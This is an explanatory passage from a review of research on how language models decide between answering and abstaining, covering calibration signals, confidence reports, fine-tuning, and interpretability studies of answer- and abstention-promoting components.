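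A model's internal signs of knowing an answer can be unreliable when the fact is outdated. If its training text ends before an election, that text may contain the previous prime minister's name thousands of times, so the model has every internal sign of knowing the answer. To avoid misleading the user, its answer has to allow for the possibility that someone else now holds the office. An answer key as old as the training text would mark the old name as correct, and training would then reinforce it.

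A signal that detects wrong answers can transfer poorly to detecting unanswerable questions. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong factual answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, but averaged only about 0.53, barely above chance, when Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no definitive answer, reading passages that lack the answer, and problems with a supporting document removed. One likely reason is that a model can repeat the same unsupported answer in every sample, or consistently reply that nobody knows, and both give low entropy.

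Fine-tuning can have the same limitation. Shangbin Feng and colleagues (2024), cited by Luo and colleagues, found that abstention learned through instruction tuning generalizes poorly across domains. In the Tülu models, the first round of fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention on problems with missing premises while improving it elsewhere. Kirichenko and colleagues think the fine-tuning data may have contained too few such problems.

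To test whether abstention transfers to new kinds of questions, a developer should leave at least one whole kind of unanswerable question out of training. Holding back some trivia questions isn't enough, because a model can do well on new trivia by abstaining when it sees an unfamiliar name. The test should also pair each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one, which R-Tuning's false-premise tests did not do.

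### Whether stated confidence reflects knowledge

Kumaran and colleagues found in 2026 that a model's stated confidence tracks its commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness, so asking for a confidence report doesn't establish what knowledge the model has.

Commitment to an answer usually goes with correctness, so confidence reports that track commitment can look well calibrated on ordinary questions. But a model can also be committed to a wrong answer, and training on its own confidence fails in the same cases. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" in all ten samples when asked for Australia's capital, and "Paris" in all ten when asked for France's. If its reported confidence reflects only commitment, it will be equally high for both answers.

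A tester can look for this by taking only the questions on which all the sampled answers agree, then checking whether the model reports higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. An AUROC near 0.5 on these questions would mean that the reported confidence adds no information beyond the agreement itself. An overall AUROC can't show this because it also includes the easy comparisons between questions with consistent answers and questions with varying ones.

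### Parts of the model that favour answering or abstaining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's interpretability team traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or abstains. They found a group of internal features, patterns of activity with a recognizable meaning, that represent "can't answer" and are active by default when a user asks a question. If the question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features turn these off and the model answers. The "can't answer" features stay on for an unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, and the model says it doesn't know.

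The researchers then activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, and the model said that he played chess. This shows that the features affect the decision to answer. They may also explain some errors. The model recognized the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but when asked for a paper he had written, it named a famous one by other people. Familiarity with the name had switched off the default even though the model lacked the particular fact. The evidence comes from a few prompts to one model, so it doesn't show how many errors arise this way.

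Nguyen and colleagues studied the decision to answer or abstain across their ten models, using unanswerable questions instead of unfamiliar names. Just before the model wrote its first token, they took the highest raw score among tokens that would begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that would begin an abstention. The model tended to answer when this margin was positive, and the margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

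The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had considerable information about which questions were answerable. But the margin was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each feed-forward layer, the two main kinds of component in these models, to find the parts responsible. A gate at 0 removes the component's output, and a gate at 1 leaves it unchanged. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with pressure to open all the gates and then with pressure to close them. Components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close count as answer-promoting, and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open count as abstention-promoting. Together, the two groups made up a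 median of 5.2% of each model's components. The answer-promoting ones tended to be in earlier layers, so the signal to abstain often came late and was too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

Removing the abstention-promoting components switched 17.1% of cases from abstaining to answering and 7.8% from answering to abstaining. The AUROC of the margin fell by only 0.03, because most of the switched cases were borderline. Removing the answer-promoting components unexpectedly also made the models answer more often, switching 31.7% of cases to answering and 3.4% to abstaining. It lowered the AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing random components.

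This is partly because the method counts a component as answer-promoting if it pushes towards an answer more strongly on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Such components carry much of the information about which questions are answerable, so removing them leaves the model unable to distinguish the two.

The researchers also amplified the components by up to three times. The first column below is the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered, and the second is the share of answerable questions on which they abstained.

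| Intervention | Unanswerable, but answered | Answerable, but abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify answer-promoting components | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Amplify abstention-promoting components | 19.7% | 41.5% |

With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the models make the right decision about 69% of the time in all three rows. Amplification changes how readily they answer, much like moving a cut-off, but doesn't make them better at choosing when to answer. Amplifying the answer-promoting components to ten times their normal strength nearly eliminated needless abstention. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components didn't stop the models from answering unanswerable questions, even at a thousand times normal strength, though a model pushed that far is no longer operating normally.

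Reading the components worked better than amplifying them. A small classifier that used their separate contributions to the margin made the right decision 81.4% of the time and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same kind of classifier using random components was right only 69% of the time, no better than the models themselves. But an existing method that reads a model's full internal activity reached 79%, so finding these particular components adds little. Most of the gain comes from using internal information that the models don't use in their own decisions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain.

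The two circuit studies differ on whether models abstain by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku does, and familiarity overrides that default. In the smaller open models, the push to answer builds up first and the push to abstain comes late. Both results may be right, because the models, the methods and the reasons for abstaining all differ. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, so their study can't explain why a model names Sydney as Australia's capital.

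Their margin could still help a developer check what abstention training changed. If training lowers the margin by about the same amount on answerable and unanswerable questions, the AUROC stays the same and the model has only become more cautious. If the AUROC rises on kinds of questions absent from training, the model has become better at recognizing when to abstain.
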